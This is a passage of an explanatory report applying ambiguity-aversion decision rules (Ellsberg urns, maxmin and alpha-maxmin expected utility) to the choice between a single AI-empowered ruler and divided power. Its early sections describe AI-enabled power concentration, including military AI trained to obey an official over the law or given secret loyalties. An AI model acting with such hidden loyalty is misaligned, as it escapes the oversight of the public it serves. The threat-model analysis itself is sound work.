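# Ambiguity aversion and the unknown values of rulers empowered by AI

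## Choosing who holds power when their values are unknown

Ambiguity aversion is a preference for options with known probabilities over otherwise similar options with unknown ones. For the same prize, an ambiguity-averse person would rather bet on a fair coin than on a bent coin that could favour either side. Economists have studied this preference since the early 1960s, mostly with urns and small sums of money, and have developed several formal rules for choosing when probabilities are unknown.

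The same rules apply to choosing who holds AI-based power. Advanced AI might let one person or a small group take lasting control of the long-term future, and nobody has a reliable estimate of the probability that such a ruler would have good values. Keeping power divided among many people is uncertain too, because the arrangement might break down. Since both arrangements have unknown probabilities, and there is more than one way of being wary of them, it takes further argument to show that a wary person should want power divided.

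### A single ruler and divided power

Here, a *single ruler* is one person or small group with decisive and lasting control through AI. Under *divided power*, many parties hold AI-based power and none can override the rest.

Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, give a definition similar to the first, in which AI enables a single actor or small group to "severely disempower a majority of people" and the resulting order sustains itself so that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. The permanence matters a great deal, since a bad ruler whom people can remove after a few years is a far smaller problem. Their definition doesn't specify what the ruler does next. On most moral views, losing any say over the future is a serious harm, but a ruler could inflict that harm and then govern either generously or monstrously.

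Past rulers were limited by their need for other people. Stead and Hobbs point out that heads of state relied on a coalition of generals, intelligence services and senior officials, any of whom might turn on them. Ordinary people kept a stake in the system because rulers needed their labour, military service and cooperation in government. If loyal AI systems did this work, the ruler could do without both groups. Death and slow changes in a society's values have also ended many regimes, and values embedded in AI systems could survive both.

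*Extreme power concentration*, published by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that running Amazon takes 1.5 million. Whoever directs an effort of that size has to persuade many people that the work is at least acceptable, but someone with an AI workforce would not. A coup might need very few human soldiers if developers had trained military AI systems to obey an official instead of the law, or had given them a secret loyalty to someone else. Power could also concentrate more slowly. Governments have a financial reason to keep their citizens healthy and content, because such citizens work and pay taxes, but that reason would weaken if AI companies supplied nearly all the revenue.

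None of this is inevitable. 80,000 Hours also lists forces that could keep power distributed. AI that improves AI might not produce runaway progress, in which case laggards could catch up, and commercial competition might keep strong models available to consumers. Seizing one government would also fall well short of controlling the future, because no single institution today makes all the important decisions. So people may never make a single choice between one ruler and divided power. They may instead make a series of smaller choices, such as whether to merge a country's AI projects under one council. Still, it is easiest to see what ambiguity aversion recommends by considering the single choice.

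### Uncertainty with and without probabilities

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the American economist Frank Knight drew the distinction that most later work starts from. He used "risk" for cases in which people know how outcomes are distributed over a group of instances, either by calculation or from past statistics, and "uncertainty" for cases in which they do not, usually because the situation is "in a high degree unique". An insurer can estimate the risk of fire by counting fires across thousands of houses, but there have been no rulers empowered by advanced AI to count, and past dictators are at best a loose comparison. Later economists mostly call Knight's second category *ambiguity*, meaning uncertainty in which no single probability for each outcome is justified, and use "uncertainty" for both categories.

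Knight thought measurable uncertainty so different from the unmeasurable kind that it "is not in effect an uncertainty at all". But he added that the difference has no effect on conduct when only an individual case is at issue, because the person turns an opinion into a fraction, a number of successes in a number of trials, and feels about it as about any other probability. He thought people seldom treat a case as wholly isolated, except when a decision stakes a whole fortune or a life. Choosing a permanent ruler, which is done once, looks like that exception. If Knight was right about it, the chooser would treat a vague guess like known odds, and ambiguity aversion would not affect the choice.

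In the same year, John Maynard Keynes attacked the idea that every probability is a number. For Keynes, a probability was the degree of belief that the evidence makes rational. He held that this degree often has no numerical value, and that two such degrees sometimes cannot be ranked. Zappia (2021), in *Keynes's Treatise on Probability at 100 years*, argues that this is the *Treatise*'s most enduring message for decision theory, because it allows a person's beliefs to be represented by an interval instead of a single number.

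Sixteen years later, Keynes (1937) gave better-known examples in *The General Theory of Employment*. In his sense of the word, roulette is not uncertain and the weather is only moderately so, but the prospect of a European war was uncertain, and so was the position of private wealth-owners in the social system of 1970. "We simply do not know," he wrote of such matters. The question about wealth-owners resembles the question about rulers, since it concerns who will hold power in a future society and on what terms. Keynes also noticed that the need to act pushes practical people to behave as though they had done the calculation anyway.

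Total ignorance is rare, though. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Sunstein (2024) describes bounded uncertainty, in which people know that a probability lies between, say, 10% and 20%, but nothing more. A range as narrow as 1.99% to 2% is practically risk, while 1% to 99% is close to Knight's pure uncertainty. Most honest opinions about a future ruler's values probably fall between these extremes.

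Many theorists reject all of this. As Zappia recounts, Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti argued from betting that degrees of belief must be precise numbers. If a person's odds are inconsistent, they argued, an opponent can offer a set of bets on which that person loses whatever happens. In 1954 the American statistician Leonard Savage showed that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms acts as if she gave every event one probability and maximised expected utility, the average of the utilities of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Savage considered letting some comparisons stay undecided, but guessed that this would prove "a blind alley". On his view, the chance that a ruler has good values is a single probability, like that of any other event, and you can find it from the odds at which you would bet.

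### Ellsberg's urns

Daniel Ellsberg, then a strategic analyst at the RAND Corporation, looked for choices in which sensible people would knowingly break Savage's axioms. He based his case on two imaginary bets in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961).

The simpler bet uses two urns. The known urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls. The unknown urn also holds 100 red and black balls, but the chooser has no information about the mix. She bets on a colour and wins $100 if she draws it. Most people would rather draw from the known urn whether they are betting on red or on black.

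Suppose such a person has a single probability *r* for drawing red from the unknown urn. Her first preference implies that *r* is less than 1/2. Her second implies that the chance of black, 1 − *r*, is less than 1/2, so *r* must also be more than 1/2, which is impossible. Suspecting that the unknown urn is short of red balls wouldn't explain her preferences, because she should then be keen to bet on black from that urn.

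The other bet uses one urn of 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the remaining sixty are black or yellow in an unknown mix. The chooser picks one bet from each pair:

| | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1: bet on red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Pair 1: bet on black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| Pair 2: bet on red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Pair 2: bet on black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

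Most people choose red in the first pair and "black or yellow" in the second. The first choice implies that red is more likely than black, but the second implies the reverse, because the chance of yellow cancels from both sides. This is the same contradiction as before, and here it comes from violating the axiom economists usually call the sure-thing principle. Within each pair, a yellow ball pays the same whichever bet the chooser takes, so by that principle yellow should not affect her choice. For most people it does, because adding yellow turns black from a bet with unknown odds into one with a known 2/3 chance of winning.

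Ellsberg tried the bets on some leading theorists. Paul Samuelson and Gerard Debreu kept to Savage's axioms. Howard Raiffa tended to break them and felt guilty about it, and Savage himself broke them. Ellsberg wanted to know what people would stand by after reflection, and several theorists who understood the axioms stood by their violations. That is some evidence against Knight's claim about isolated cases, since each bet is a single draw and people still care whether they know the odds. Theorists still disagree about whether they *should* care, and how common the pattern is among other people is a question for experiments. A minority deliberately chose the unknown urn, and Ellsberg regarded them as no less reasonable than the rest. Some people might likewise prefer a ruler whose values are unknown, drawn to the chance that the ruler is more likely to be good than anyone can show.

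When no single probability fits, the usual replacement is a *set of probabilities*, which contains every probability assignment that the chooser regards as reasonable. In the three-colour urn, the chance of red is 1/3 in every member of the set, while the chance of black can be anything from 0 to 2/3. A bet on red is therefore worth $33.33 on average whichever member is correct, and a bet on black is worth anything from $0 to $66.67. The midpoint of that range is also $33.33, so a chooser who went by midpoints would be indifferent between red and black. The usual preference for red must therefore come from a dislike of the range itself. Ellsberg described this attitude as mild. In his account, people do not expect the worst, but they act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates imply.

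### Why this is different from risk aversion

A person who takes $45 for certain over a fair coin toss for $100 is risk averse, because the toss is worth $50 on average. She knows the odds, so we can't tell from her choice how she feels about ambiguity.

Ellsberg's bets isolate ambiguity by holding the prizes fixed at $100 or nothing. If $100 has a utility of 1 and $0 a utility of 0, the expected utility of each bet is the probability of winning it. Even a strong dislike of large gambles cannot make one of these bets better than another. Someone can be averse to ambiguity without being averse to risk, and vice versa.

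Two complaints about a single ruler are easy to confuse. One is that the ruler might be terrible, which concerns the spread of possible outcomes and would hold even if everyone knew the odds. The other, which is the only one about ambiguity, is that nobody knows how likely a terrible ruler is.

To keep them apart, let utility mean the moral value of the future for everyone it affects, not the chooser's own wealth or comfort, and let it include whatever caution about known odds is appropriate. On this scale, a certain future worth 40 is as good as a 70% chance of 100 and a 30% chance of −100. A reader who finds that trade unacceptable, because a terrible future is much worse than a good one is good, would need to replace the −100 with a lower number. Any caution that remains after that is about the probabilities.

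### The running example

Here is a numerical version of the choice. The numbers are invented, and nothing in the evidence about real rulers fixes them.

| | If it goes well | If it goes badly | Chance that it goes well | Expected value | Value at the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single ruler | 100 (good values) | −100 (bad values) | 0.45 to 0.95 | −10 to 90 | 40 |
| Divided power | 60 (it holds) | −20 (it breaks down) | 0.5 to 0.9 | 20 to 52 | 36 |

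If *p* is the chance that the ruler has good values, a single ruler is worth 100*p* − 100(1 − *p*), or 200*p* − 100. If *q* is the chance that divided power holds, divided power is worth 60*q* − 20(1 − *q*), or 80*q* − 20. The set of probabilities contains every pair of *p* and *q* within the two ranges. Both midpoints are 0.7, where the single ruler is worth 40 and divided power is worth 36.

Ellsberg's chooser can pick an urn with known odds, but here both arrangements are ambiguous. The ambiguity matters more for a single ruler, whose expected value varies by 100 points across the set, than for divided power, whose expected value varies by 32. Most of this difference comes from the higher stakes, and only a little from greater ignorance about the ruler. The range for *p* is slightly wider than the range for *q*, but a given change in *p* has two and a half times the effect of the same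 change in *q*, because good and bad rulers are 200 points apart while success and breakdown under divided power are only 80 apart. If the range for *p* were as narrow as the range for *q*, the ruler's expected value would still vary by 80 points.

Sometimes one option is best across the whole range of probabilities. Sunstein gives the example of a regulation that costs $100 million and has benefits between $150 million and $5 billion. Regulators should go ahead without knowing the exact benefits, since even the lowest figure exceeds the cost. The running example is different because, depending on *p* and *q*, the single ruler can be as much as 70 points better than divided power or as much as 62 points worse.

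A chooser who is neutral about ambiguity and goes by the midpoints will pick the single ruler, by 40 to 36, but the case for using midpoints is weak. One way to arrive at a midpoint is to treat every value in a range as equally likely. Sunstein objects that this is arbitrary, because a person with no information about the probabilities has no reason to think they are equal. The choice of convention matters because the ruler's lead is so small. If divided power stays at its midpoint, lowering the ruler's chance of good values from 0.70 to 0.68 produces a tie. This leaves open whether aversion to ambiguity should reverse the ranking.

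## Judging each arrangement by its least favourable probabilities

The simplest cautious rule, *maximin*, does not use probabilities. The chooser picks the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. In the running example, the worst outcome is −100 under a single ruler and −20 under divided power, so she picks divided power. She would do so even if she knew that the ruler had a 99% chance of having good values.

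The rule goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald, who set it out in a 1950 book. *The Mighty Maximin and worst-case analysis*, an online guide, presents it as a game against an antagonistic Nature that responds to each choice with the most damaging circumstances. This picture fits rulers a little better than it fits the weather, since people who want permanent power may well hide their values. But a chooser can allow for that without a special rule. So8res, a writer on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a bookmaker who offers even odds on a tennis match where one player is much stronger. The bookmaker may know which one, so even someone who works with a single probability should hesitate to bet. Likewise, if the people who seek control tend to be the wrong ones, the chooser should lower her estimate of *p*, the chance that the ruler has good values, and then apply whatever rule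 she likes.

### Maxmin expected utility

Maximin also throws away information. The chooser in the running example believes that *p* is at least 0.45, and this ought to count for something. It does count in Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, which appeared in a journal in 1989 and became the standard model of ambiguity aversion. The two economists start from a person with too little information to settle on one probability assignment. She keeps a set of them, works out an option's expected utility under each, and values the option at the lowest figure:

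*V*(*f*) = min over all *P* in *C* of E_*P*[*u*(*f*)]

Here *f* is the option, *u* is utility, *C* is the set of probabilities, and E_*P* is the average under the assignment *P*. She then picks the option with the highest *V*.

The ruler's lowest expected value is −10, at *p* = 0.45. Divided power's lowest is 20, when the chance that it holds, *q*, is 0.5. Divided power is therefore ahead by 30 points, whereas the ruler is ahead by 4 at the midpoints. Because only the bottom of each range matters, the ruler would still be worth −10 if new evidence showed that *p* might be as high as 1. The 20 is the lowest expected value of divided power, which could still break down and leave everyone at −20.

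The rule also reproduces the usual choices in Ellsberg's three-colour urn. The chooser bets on red rather than black because there may be no black balls, and on "black or yellow" rather than "red or yellow" because there may be no yellow ones.

### The axioms and the theorem

Gilboa and Schmeidler derive the rule from six conditions on preferences, four of which are routine. First, the chooser can rank any two options, and her rankings are transitive. Second, small enough changes in the odds do not reverse a strict preference. Third, if one option does at least as well as another however things turn out, she likes it at least as much. Fourth, she is not indifferent among all the options.

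The other two conditions concern mixtures, in which a device with known odds, such as a fair coin, decides which of two options she gets. Under *certainty independence*, mixing both options with the same certain outcome never changes their ranking. Suppose a fair coin decides between the arrangement she chose and a certain future worth 40. The value of the ruler rises from −10 to 15 and the value of divided power rises from 20 to 30, so divided power still ranks higher.

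Standard expected utility theory needs more than this, because it requires the ranking to stay the same when both options are mixed with any third option. Take the urn with an unknown mix of red and black balls, and give the prize a utility of 1. A bet on red might be worth 0, and so might a bet on black, so the chooser is indifferent between them. Now mix each of them half and half with a bet on black. The red bet becomes an even chance of winning, regardless of the mix in the urn, and is worth 0.5. The black bet is unchanged and still worth 0, so she is no longer indifferent. She has hedged by combining two bets so that the gains of one offset the losses of the other. Gilboa and Schmeidler object to the standard condition because it ignores hedging. They also think that people can picture a mixture with a sure thing more easily than a mixture with an arbitrary option, and so are less likely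 to reverse their preferences when the mixture is with a sure thing.

The remaining condition, *uncertainty aversion*, is that if she is indifferent between two options, she likes a mixture of them at least as much as either one. Sharing power among several rulers is not necessarily a mixture in this sense.

Anyone whose preferences meet the conditions chooses as if she had a utility function and a set of probabilities and applied the formula, and anyone who applies the formula meets the conditions. Her preferences determine the set uniquely, and the utility function up to the choice of zero and unit. To build the set from her preferences, the proof gives every option a sure equivalent, then finds for each option a probability assignment under which that option is worth exactly its sure equivalent and every other option is worth at least its own. The set consists of these assignments and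 their weighted averages.

A set with a single member also satisfies all the conditions, and the formula then reduces to ordinary expected utility. So the theorem does not require anyone to dislike ambiguity. It describes how a person chooses if she has preferences of this kind, and whether she should have them is a separate question.

Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025) reach the rule more directly in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, using two conditions from earlier work by Gilboa and others. Their route makes the point of disagreement easier to see. The first condition is that if one option is at least as good as another on every assignment in the set, it should be ranked at least as high. The second is that a sure thing should be chosen over an uncertain option that is not at least as good on every assignment. Both arrangements can be compared with a certain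 future worth 10. Divided power is worth at least 20 on every assignment, so it ranks above the certain future. The ruler might be worth only −10, so the certain future ranks above the ruler. Divided power therefore ranks above the ruler.

This result depends on the second condition, which makes the certain option the default. If she instead takes the uncertain option unless the certain one is at least as good on every assignment, the same reasoning favours the ruler by 90 to 52. Anyone arguing for maxmin expected utility therefore has to defend the default to certainty. Many people would find that default natural for an irreversible choice about everyone's future, but neither arrangement in the running example is the certain option.

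### Judging two options by incompatible probabilities

The rule finds each option's minimum separately. That causes no trouble in the running example, since the set contains every pair of *p* and *q*, including the pair at which both arrangements do worst. But the two chances might be linked. Strong central institutions might screen a future ruler well and also make it easier for one faction to overrun the rest, so that a high *p* goes with a low *q*. Suppose that the reasonable pairs run in a straight line between these two cases:

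| | *p* | *q* | Single ruler | Divided power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak institutions | 0.45 | 0.9 | −10 | 52 |
| Strong institutions | 0.95 | 0.5 | 90 | 20 |
| Value under maxmin expected utility | | | −10 | 20 |

The chooser compares −10 for the ruler with 20 for divided power, although no single pair in the set gives both figures. She gets the first by assuming that institutions are weak and the second by assuming that they are strong. If she were sure they were strong, she would prefer the ruler by 70 points.

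So8res describes the same thing with a coin whose chance of heads is somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6. One bet costs 50 cents and pays $1.10 on heads, and another costs the same and pays $1.10 on tails. A chooser who follows the rule turns down the first because the chance of heads might be 0.4, for an average loss of 6 cents. She turns down the second because the chance of heads might be 0.6. Yet she accepts the two together, since they guarantee a profit of 10 cents. Someone who assigned heads a single probability would accept at least one of the bets, because at least one is favourable at any chance of heads.

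This looks less strange if the values are read as guarantees instead of forecasts. For each bet taken alone, the chooser cannot be sure that the expected value is positive. This does not require her to believe that heads is both unlikely and likely. The rule also cannot lead her to an option that does worse than another on every assignment in the set, because the worse option's minimum would be lower too.

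Other cautious rules compare the options under the same assignment of probabilities, and they can give the opposite answer. One is *minimax regret*, which Savage suggested and Gilboa and Schmeidler distinguish from their own rule. When it is applied to sets of probabilities, the chooser minimizes the most she could lose, in expected value, by picking the wrong option. She could forgo up to 62 points by picking the ruler and up to 70 by picking divided power, so she picks the ruler, by a narrow margin. A cautious person who instead wanted the highest worst-case expected value would pick divided power.

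### Who fixes the set

The theorem derives the set from the chooser's preferences, so she cannot use it to decide which set to adopt. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues call the set in Gilboa and Schmeidler's model "purely subjective", with no formal link to any information about probabilities. The set can therefore reflect her attitude to ambiguity as well as her evidence. In the three-colour urn, a chooser who admits every possible mix values a bet on black at nothing, and would rather have a known 1-in-90 chance of the same prize. Hardly anyone is that cautious. A person with Ellsberg's milder attitude might act as if there were between 20 and 40 black balls, so that the bet is worth at least $22.22. She has no evidence against the other mixes, and her set is narrower only because she minds the ambiguity less.

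This matters when judging rulers because an observer cannot tell whether a lower bound of 0.45 reflects what someone knows about powerful people or how much she dislikes not knowing. If the bound already includes a margin for caution, judging the ruler by it counts the caution twice.

A stricter approach, taken by Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, is to treat the set as a given part of the problem, fixed before anyone's preferences come in. Their policy maker deciding on climate policy has a set made up of the climate models she considers, and each model needs a substantive motivation or a scientific basis. By that standard, someone who puts *p* at 0.45 should be able to say how such rulers would come to power, what unchecked power would do to them, and why this gives 0.45 and not 0.3. Nobody has a model of future rulers comparable to a climate model, so the ends of the range would come from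 judgement. Under this rule, those ends determine which arrangement ranks higher, and a lower bound for *p* above 0.6 would put the ruler first.

If a committee makes the judgement, it might admit every assignment of probabilities that at least one member finds reasonable. The member most pessimistic about rulers then sets the ruler's value, the member most pessimistic about divided power sets the value of divided power, and the other members have no influence.

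### Admitting every probability

Someone might argue that nobody knows anything about such rulers, so the set should contain every probability from 0 to 1. That set includes a probability of 1 for the worst outcome. Each arrangement's lowest expected utility is then the utility of its worst outcome, −100 for the ruler and −20 for divided power, and the rule reduces to Wald's maximin.

Divided power still scores 80 points higher, but only because the example assumes that its breakdown scores no lower than −20. Breakdown could instead lead to a war that leaves a terrible ruler in charge. If divided power can also end at −100, the two arrangements tie, however unlikely that ending is, so total ignorance no longer gives a reason to prefer divided power.

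Theorists have met this problem in other fields. In slides on robust statistical methods, Giacomini, Kitagawa and Uhlig (2019) complain that an unrestricted set of probability distributions is huge and may include unrealistic ones, such as one that gives an extreme scenario a probability of 1. They propose a refined set instead. Hansen and Marinacci (2016), in *Ambiguity Aversion and Model Misspecification*, warn that if people allow too many ways for a model to be wrong, they may have little of value to say about the decision.

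Even modest knowledge breaks the tie. Suppose the chooser is confident that divided power has at most a 5% chance of ending at −100. At worst, divided power then holds with probability 0.5, ends at −20 with probability 0.45, and ends at −100 with probability 0.05. Its expected value is 30 − 9 − 5 = 16, well above the ruler's −10. Under this rule, the case for divided power therefore depends on claiming to know that the worst ending is less likely when power is divided.

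### Ignoring everything but one extreme

Maxmin expected utility evaluates each arrangement by the least favourable probabilities in a set. If the set holds only credible probabilities, the least favourable are a serious possibility, and using them doesn't mean planning for the worst thing imaginable. This is a good answer to the common complaint that the rule is absurdly pessimistic, if the complaint is about disasters.

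The answer doesn't resolve a narrower version of the complaint. If one candidate for single ruler has a chance of good values between 0.45 and 0.95, and another has a chance between 0.45 and 0.46, the rule assigns both a value of −10. Yet the first might be far better and, if the two chances are unrelated, is almost certainly at least as good. Restricting the set to credible probabilities doesn't help, because 0.45 is credible for both. The chooser would also give up divided power, whose expected value lies between 20 and 52, for a future certain to be worth 21.

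The set's edge is also suspiciously sharp. An assignment of 0.45 counts and one of 0.44 does not, although no evidence about rulers could separate them. Moving the edge from 0.45 to 0.44 lowers the ruler's score by 2 points, which is too little to change the ranking in this example. If the scores were close enough, the ranking would depend on a distinction that nobody could defend.

### Fear that the set is wrong

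A chooser who has settled on a set may still worry that the true probabilities lie outside it. Economists call this *misspecification*. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues propose a criterion for someone with this fear:

*V*(*f*) = min over all *P* of { E_*P*[*u*(*f*)] + penalty(*P*, *C*) }

The minimum now runs over every probability assignment, whether or not it is in the set *C*. The penalty is zero for assignments in *C* and grows with distance from it. Since the chooser looks for the lowest total, a large penalty makes a far-fetched assignment less likely to affect the result. If the penalty is infinite everywhere outside *C*, the formula becomes maxmin expected utility. On this view, a person who uses Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule dislikes ambiguity but trusts her set of probability assignments.

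The most convenient penalty is a number λ multiplied by relative entropy, a standard measure of how far one probability assignment departs from another. A lower λ means more fear. An earlier version of the paper, Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2020), gives a formula for this case, and it produces these values for the running example:

| λ | Single ruler | Divided power |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite (no fear) | −10 | 20 |
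| 1,000 | −14.9 | 19.2 |
| 100 | −50.7 | 12.2 |
| 10 | −94.0 | −13.1 |

At λ = 100, the assignment that determines the ruler's value puts the chance of good values at about 0.10. The expected value is then −80, and the penalty for being so far from 0.45 adds back about 29. Divided power loses much less because its outcomes are closer together. As λ approaches zero, the ruler's value approaches −100 and divided power's approaches −20, the same values that Wald's rule gives.

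The fear widens the lead of divided power, but this result needs care for two reasons. First, the evidence doesn't determine λ. Second, the formula gives the same −50.7 for a chooser who is certain that *p* is 0.45 but dislikes widely spread outcomes. Utility in the running example already includes any proper caution about known odds, so part of the extra penalty may count that caution a second time.

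In *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, Lanzani (2025) ties how much fear is reasonable to the record of the models. His agent chooses repeatedly and worries less the better the listed models explain what has happened so far. When none of the models is right, an agent who excuses too many of their failures ends up, in the long run, maximising ordinary expected utility. One who overreacts ends up using a maxmin rule, and one who judges the failures as a good statistician would keeps a moderate level of concern. Lanzani mentions regulators facing climate change, whose models have to cover unprecedented levels of human activity. Models of how people behave with unchecked AI-based power would also have to cover conditions with no precedent. But people who install a permanent ruler cannot go back to a safer action after a surprise, as Lanzani's agent can, so only the record from before the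 choice could guide them.

That record may not cover everything a ruler could want. The running example sorts rulers into good and bad, but a real ruler might have values of a kind that nobody listed. Neither the new criterion nor Lanzani's theory covers this case, because both address only wrong probabilities for listed outcomes. One of the new criterion's axioms makes two options equally good if they differ only in cases that every listed model rules out, and Lanzani fixes the possible outcomes in advance.

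The chooser can add a line for "values nobody thought of", but she then has to invent its utility. Suppose she sets it at −1,000 and moves 1% of probability to it from the bad outcome. Under maxmin expected utility, the value of the ruler falls from −10 to −19. With the fear of misspecification included at λ = 100, it falls from −51 to −540, almost entirely because of the invented utility. If she also expects unlisted values under divided power and adds the same line there, the maxmin values are −19 for the ruler and 10 for divided power, so divided power keeps almost all of its lead. With the fear included, the values are −540.2 and −539.9, and the lead shrinks to about 0.3.

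## Partial pessimism and the smooth ambiguity model

Since maxmin expected utility ignores the top of every range, an obvious repair is to count both ends. In 1951 the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a weighted average of the worst case and the best, and Frick, Iijima and Le Yaouanq (2020), in *Objective Rationality Foundations for (Dynamic) α-MEU*, trace the modern rule, *α-maxmin*, back to him:

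*V*(*f*) = α × min E_*P*[*u*(*f*)] + (1 − α) × max E_*P*[*u*(*f*)]

The minimum and maximum are taken over the chooser's set of probabilities. At α = 1 the rule is maxmin expected utility, and at α = 0 it uses only the most favourable probabilities.

### How much pessimism it takes

In the running example, a single ruler's expected value ranges from −10 to 90, so a single ruler is worth 90 − 100α. The expected value of divided power ranges from 20 to 52, so divided power is worth 52 − 32α.

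| α | Single ruler | Divided power |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 52 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 36 |
| 0.56 | 34 | 34.1 |
| 0.7 | 20 | 29.6 |
| 1 | −10 | 20 |

A person prefers divided power once their α exceeds 38/68, or about 0.56. This is modest pessimism, but slightly more than the usual choices in Ellsberg's three-colour urn require. A bet on black wins with a probability between 0 and 2/3, so it is worth 2/3 × (1 − α) of the prize, which is less than the 1/3 for red whenever α is above 0.5. Someone with α = 0.53 therefore makes the usual choices and counts as ambiguity averse, but still picks the single ruler.

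The rule avoids some of the odd results in the previous section. At any α below 1, the chooser prefers a candidate whose chance of good values is 0.45 to 0.95 to one whose chance is 0.45 to 0.46. The chooser would give up divided power for a future certain to be worth 21 only if α were above about 0.97.

But the top of the range can now decide the choice. A chooser with α = 0.6 picks divided power (32.8) over the ruler (30). Suppose someone persuades her that *p*, the chance that the ruler has good values, might be as high as 1. The ruler's value rises to 34 and she changes her mind, even though she finds the low end as reasonable as before and the range is now wider. Under maxmin expected utility, the same argument would have no effect. People who want power have an obvious motive to make such arguments.

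α-maxmin also changes the result under total ignorance. If every probability from 0 to 1 is reasonable, α-maxmin weighs the worst outcome against the best, which makes the ruler worth 100 − 200α. If divided power could also end at −100, it would be worth 60 − 160α. The two arrangements tied under maxmin in this case, but under α-maxmin even an almost completely pessimistic chooser who claims to know nothing should pick the ruler. The ruler is ahead at every α below 1 because the worst outcomes are equally bad and the ruler's best outcome is better.

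Most economists use α for the weight on the minimum, as this report does. Buchak (2023), in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, uses it for the weight on the maximum, so a value below 0.5 means ambiguity aversion. Her example is a trip to the beach whose expected utility is between 3.3 and 4.7, depending on the forecast. She values it at 3.65 when α = 0.25, which is equivalent to α = 0.75 in this report. Confusing the two conventions can reverse a recommendation. At α = 0.7, divided power is ahead by 29.6 to 20 in the table above, but if α were the weight on the maximum, the ruler would be ahead by 60 to 42.4.

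### Separating pessimism from the width of the range

Ideally, the set would describe what the chooser believes about the probabilities, and α would describe how she feels about not knowing them. In *Differentiating Ambiguity and Ambiguity Attitude* (2002; journal version 2004), Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci try to recover both from her choices. They keep Gilboa and Schmeidler's other conditions but drop uncertainty aversion, so the chooser may like or dislike ambiguity. They then look for comparisons that ambiguity doesn't affect. She *unambiguously prefers* one option to another if she still ranks it at least as high after both are mixed with any third option in any proportion, so the chance to hedge never reverses her ranking.

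Ghirardato and colleagues show that these comparisons determine a unique set of probability assignments. She unambiguously prefers one option to another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high under every assignment in the set. They treat this set as the ambiguity she perceives, and stress that it is subjective, since two people can perceive different ambiguity in the same problem. Her value for any option lies between its lowest and highest expected utility over the set, but the weight on the lowest might vary from option to option. To make the weight constant, they add an axiom that she is indifferent between two options if their lowest expected utilities are equal and their highest are too. The result is α-maxmin, with a single α that her choices determine.

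Eichberger, Grant and colleagues (2011) found in *The α-MEU model* that, with finitely many possible states, a chooser who follows α-maxmin satisfies these axioms only if α is 0 or 1. This is a serious limitation. They give an example in which the axioms hold with a continuum of states, but the running example has only four, since the ruler would be good or bad and divided power would hold or break down.

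To see the problem in the running example, suppose a chooser has α = 0.7 and the original range for *p* of 0.45 to 0.95. When she bets that the ruler is good, she acts as if *p* were 0.7 × 0.45 + 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.60. When she bets that the ruler is bad, the high end of the range is unfavourable, so she acts as if *p* were 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.45 = 0.80. Someone who thinks that only values from 0.60 to 0.80 are reasonable, and who follows maxmin expected utility, makes the same bets. Ghirardato and colleagues' method gives both people the narrower range, and with that range α has to be 1.

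More generally, Frick and colleagues prove that choices reveal whether α is above or below one half, but usually not its value. A less extreme α with a wider set produces the same choices as a more extreme α with a narrower one. All three of these choosers value the two arrangements identically:

| α | Range for *p* | Range for *q* | Single ruler | Divided power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 to 0.80 | 0.62 to 0.78 | 20 | 29.6 |
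| 0.70 | 0.45 to 0.95 | 0.50 to 0.90 | 20 | 29.6 |
| 0.67 | 0.40 to 1.00 | 0.46 to 0.94 | 20 | 29.6 |

Hartmann (2021), in *α-Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, adds that the values of α that fit given preferences form an unbroken interval. At the end nearest to one half, the set of priors is so wide that at least one prior gives some event a probability of zero, and the set can't widen any further. In the table this happens at α = 0.67, where the range for *p* reaches 1. Hartmann also supplies axioms for each fixed α other than one half. The set of priors is unique once α is fixed, but someone still has to choose α.

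So the threshold of 0.56 means nothing without a stated range.

The differences between these choosers start to matter when evidence arrives. Suppose that a candidate passes a background check that good rulers are three times as likely to pass as bad ones, and that each chooser updates every probability in her range by Bayes's rule. For the chooser in the middle row, the range for *p* becomes 0.71 to 0.98, and the ruler is worth about 58. For the chooser in the top row, it becomes 0.82 to 0.92, and the ruler is worth about 64. These two choosers now value the ruler differently, although they agreed on everything before the check. Frick and colleagues give a similar example and conclude that updating α-maxmin in this way isn't well defined if all we know about a person is her choices.

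Their solution is to ask the chooser not only which option she would pick if she had to, but also which comparisons she regards as uncontroversial, letting her leave many undecided. One option is uncontroversially better if its expected utility is at least as high under every probability assignment in her set. These comparisons distinguish the people in the table. If the alternative to the ruler is a certain future worth 10, the chooser with the narrow range finds the ruler uncontroversially better, since it is worth at least 20 on every probability she takes seriously. The chooser in the middle row doesn't, since the ruler might be worth −10. The key axiom is that when forced to choose, she prefers an option that is more secure and has more potential than its rival. Given this axiom, her two kinds of answers determine both α and the set.

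The axiom alone cannot rank the two arrangements, because divided power offers more security but the ruler offers more potential. The method also relies on people honestly reporting what they find uncontroversial. Other theorists have instead assumed a particular structure for the set. Frick and colleagues mention a version for experiments that repeat indefinitely under the same odds, but it helps little with a permanent ruler.

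Someone making her own choice can avoid most of this trouble by first using the evidence to settle on a range, and then deciding how pessimistic to be. It remains for anyone who wants to infer the right level of pessimism from people's behavior.

### Adding probabilities of probabilities

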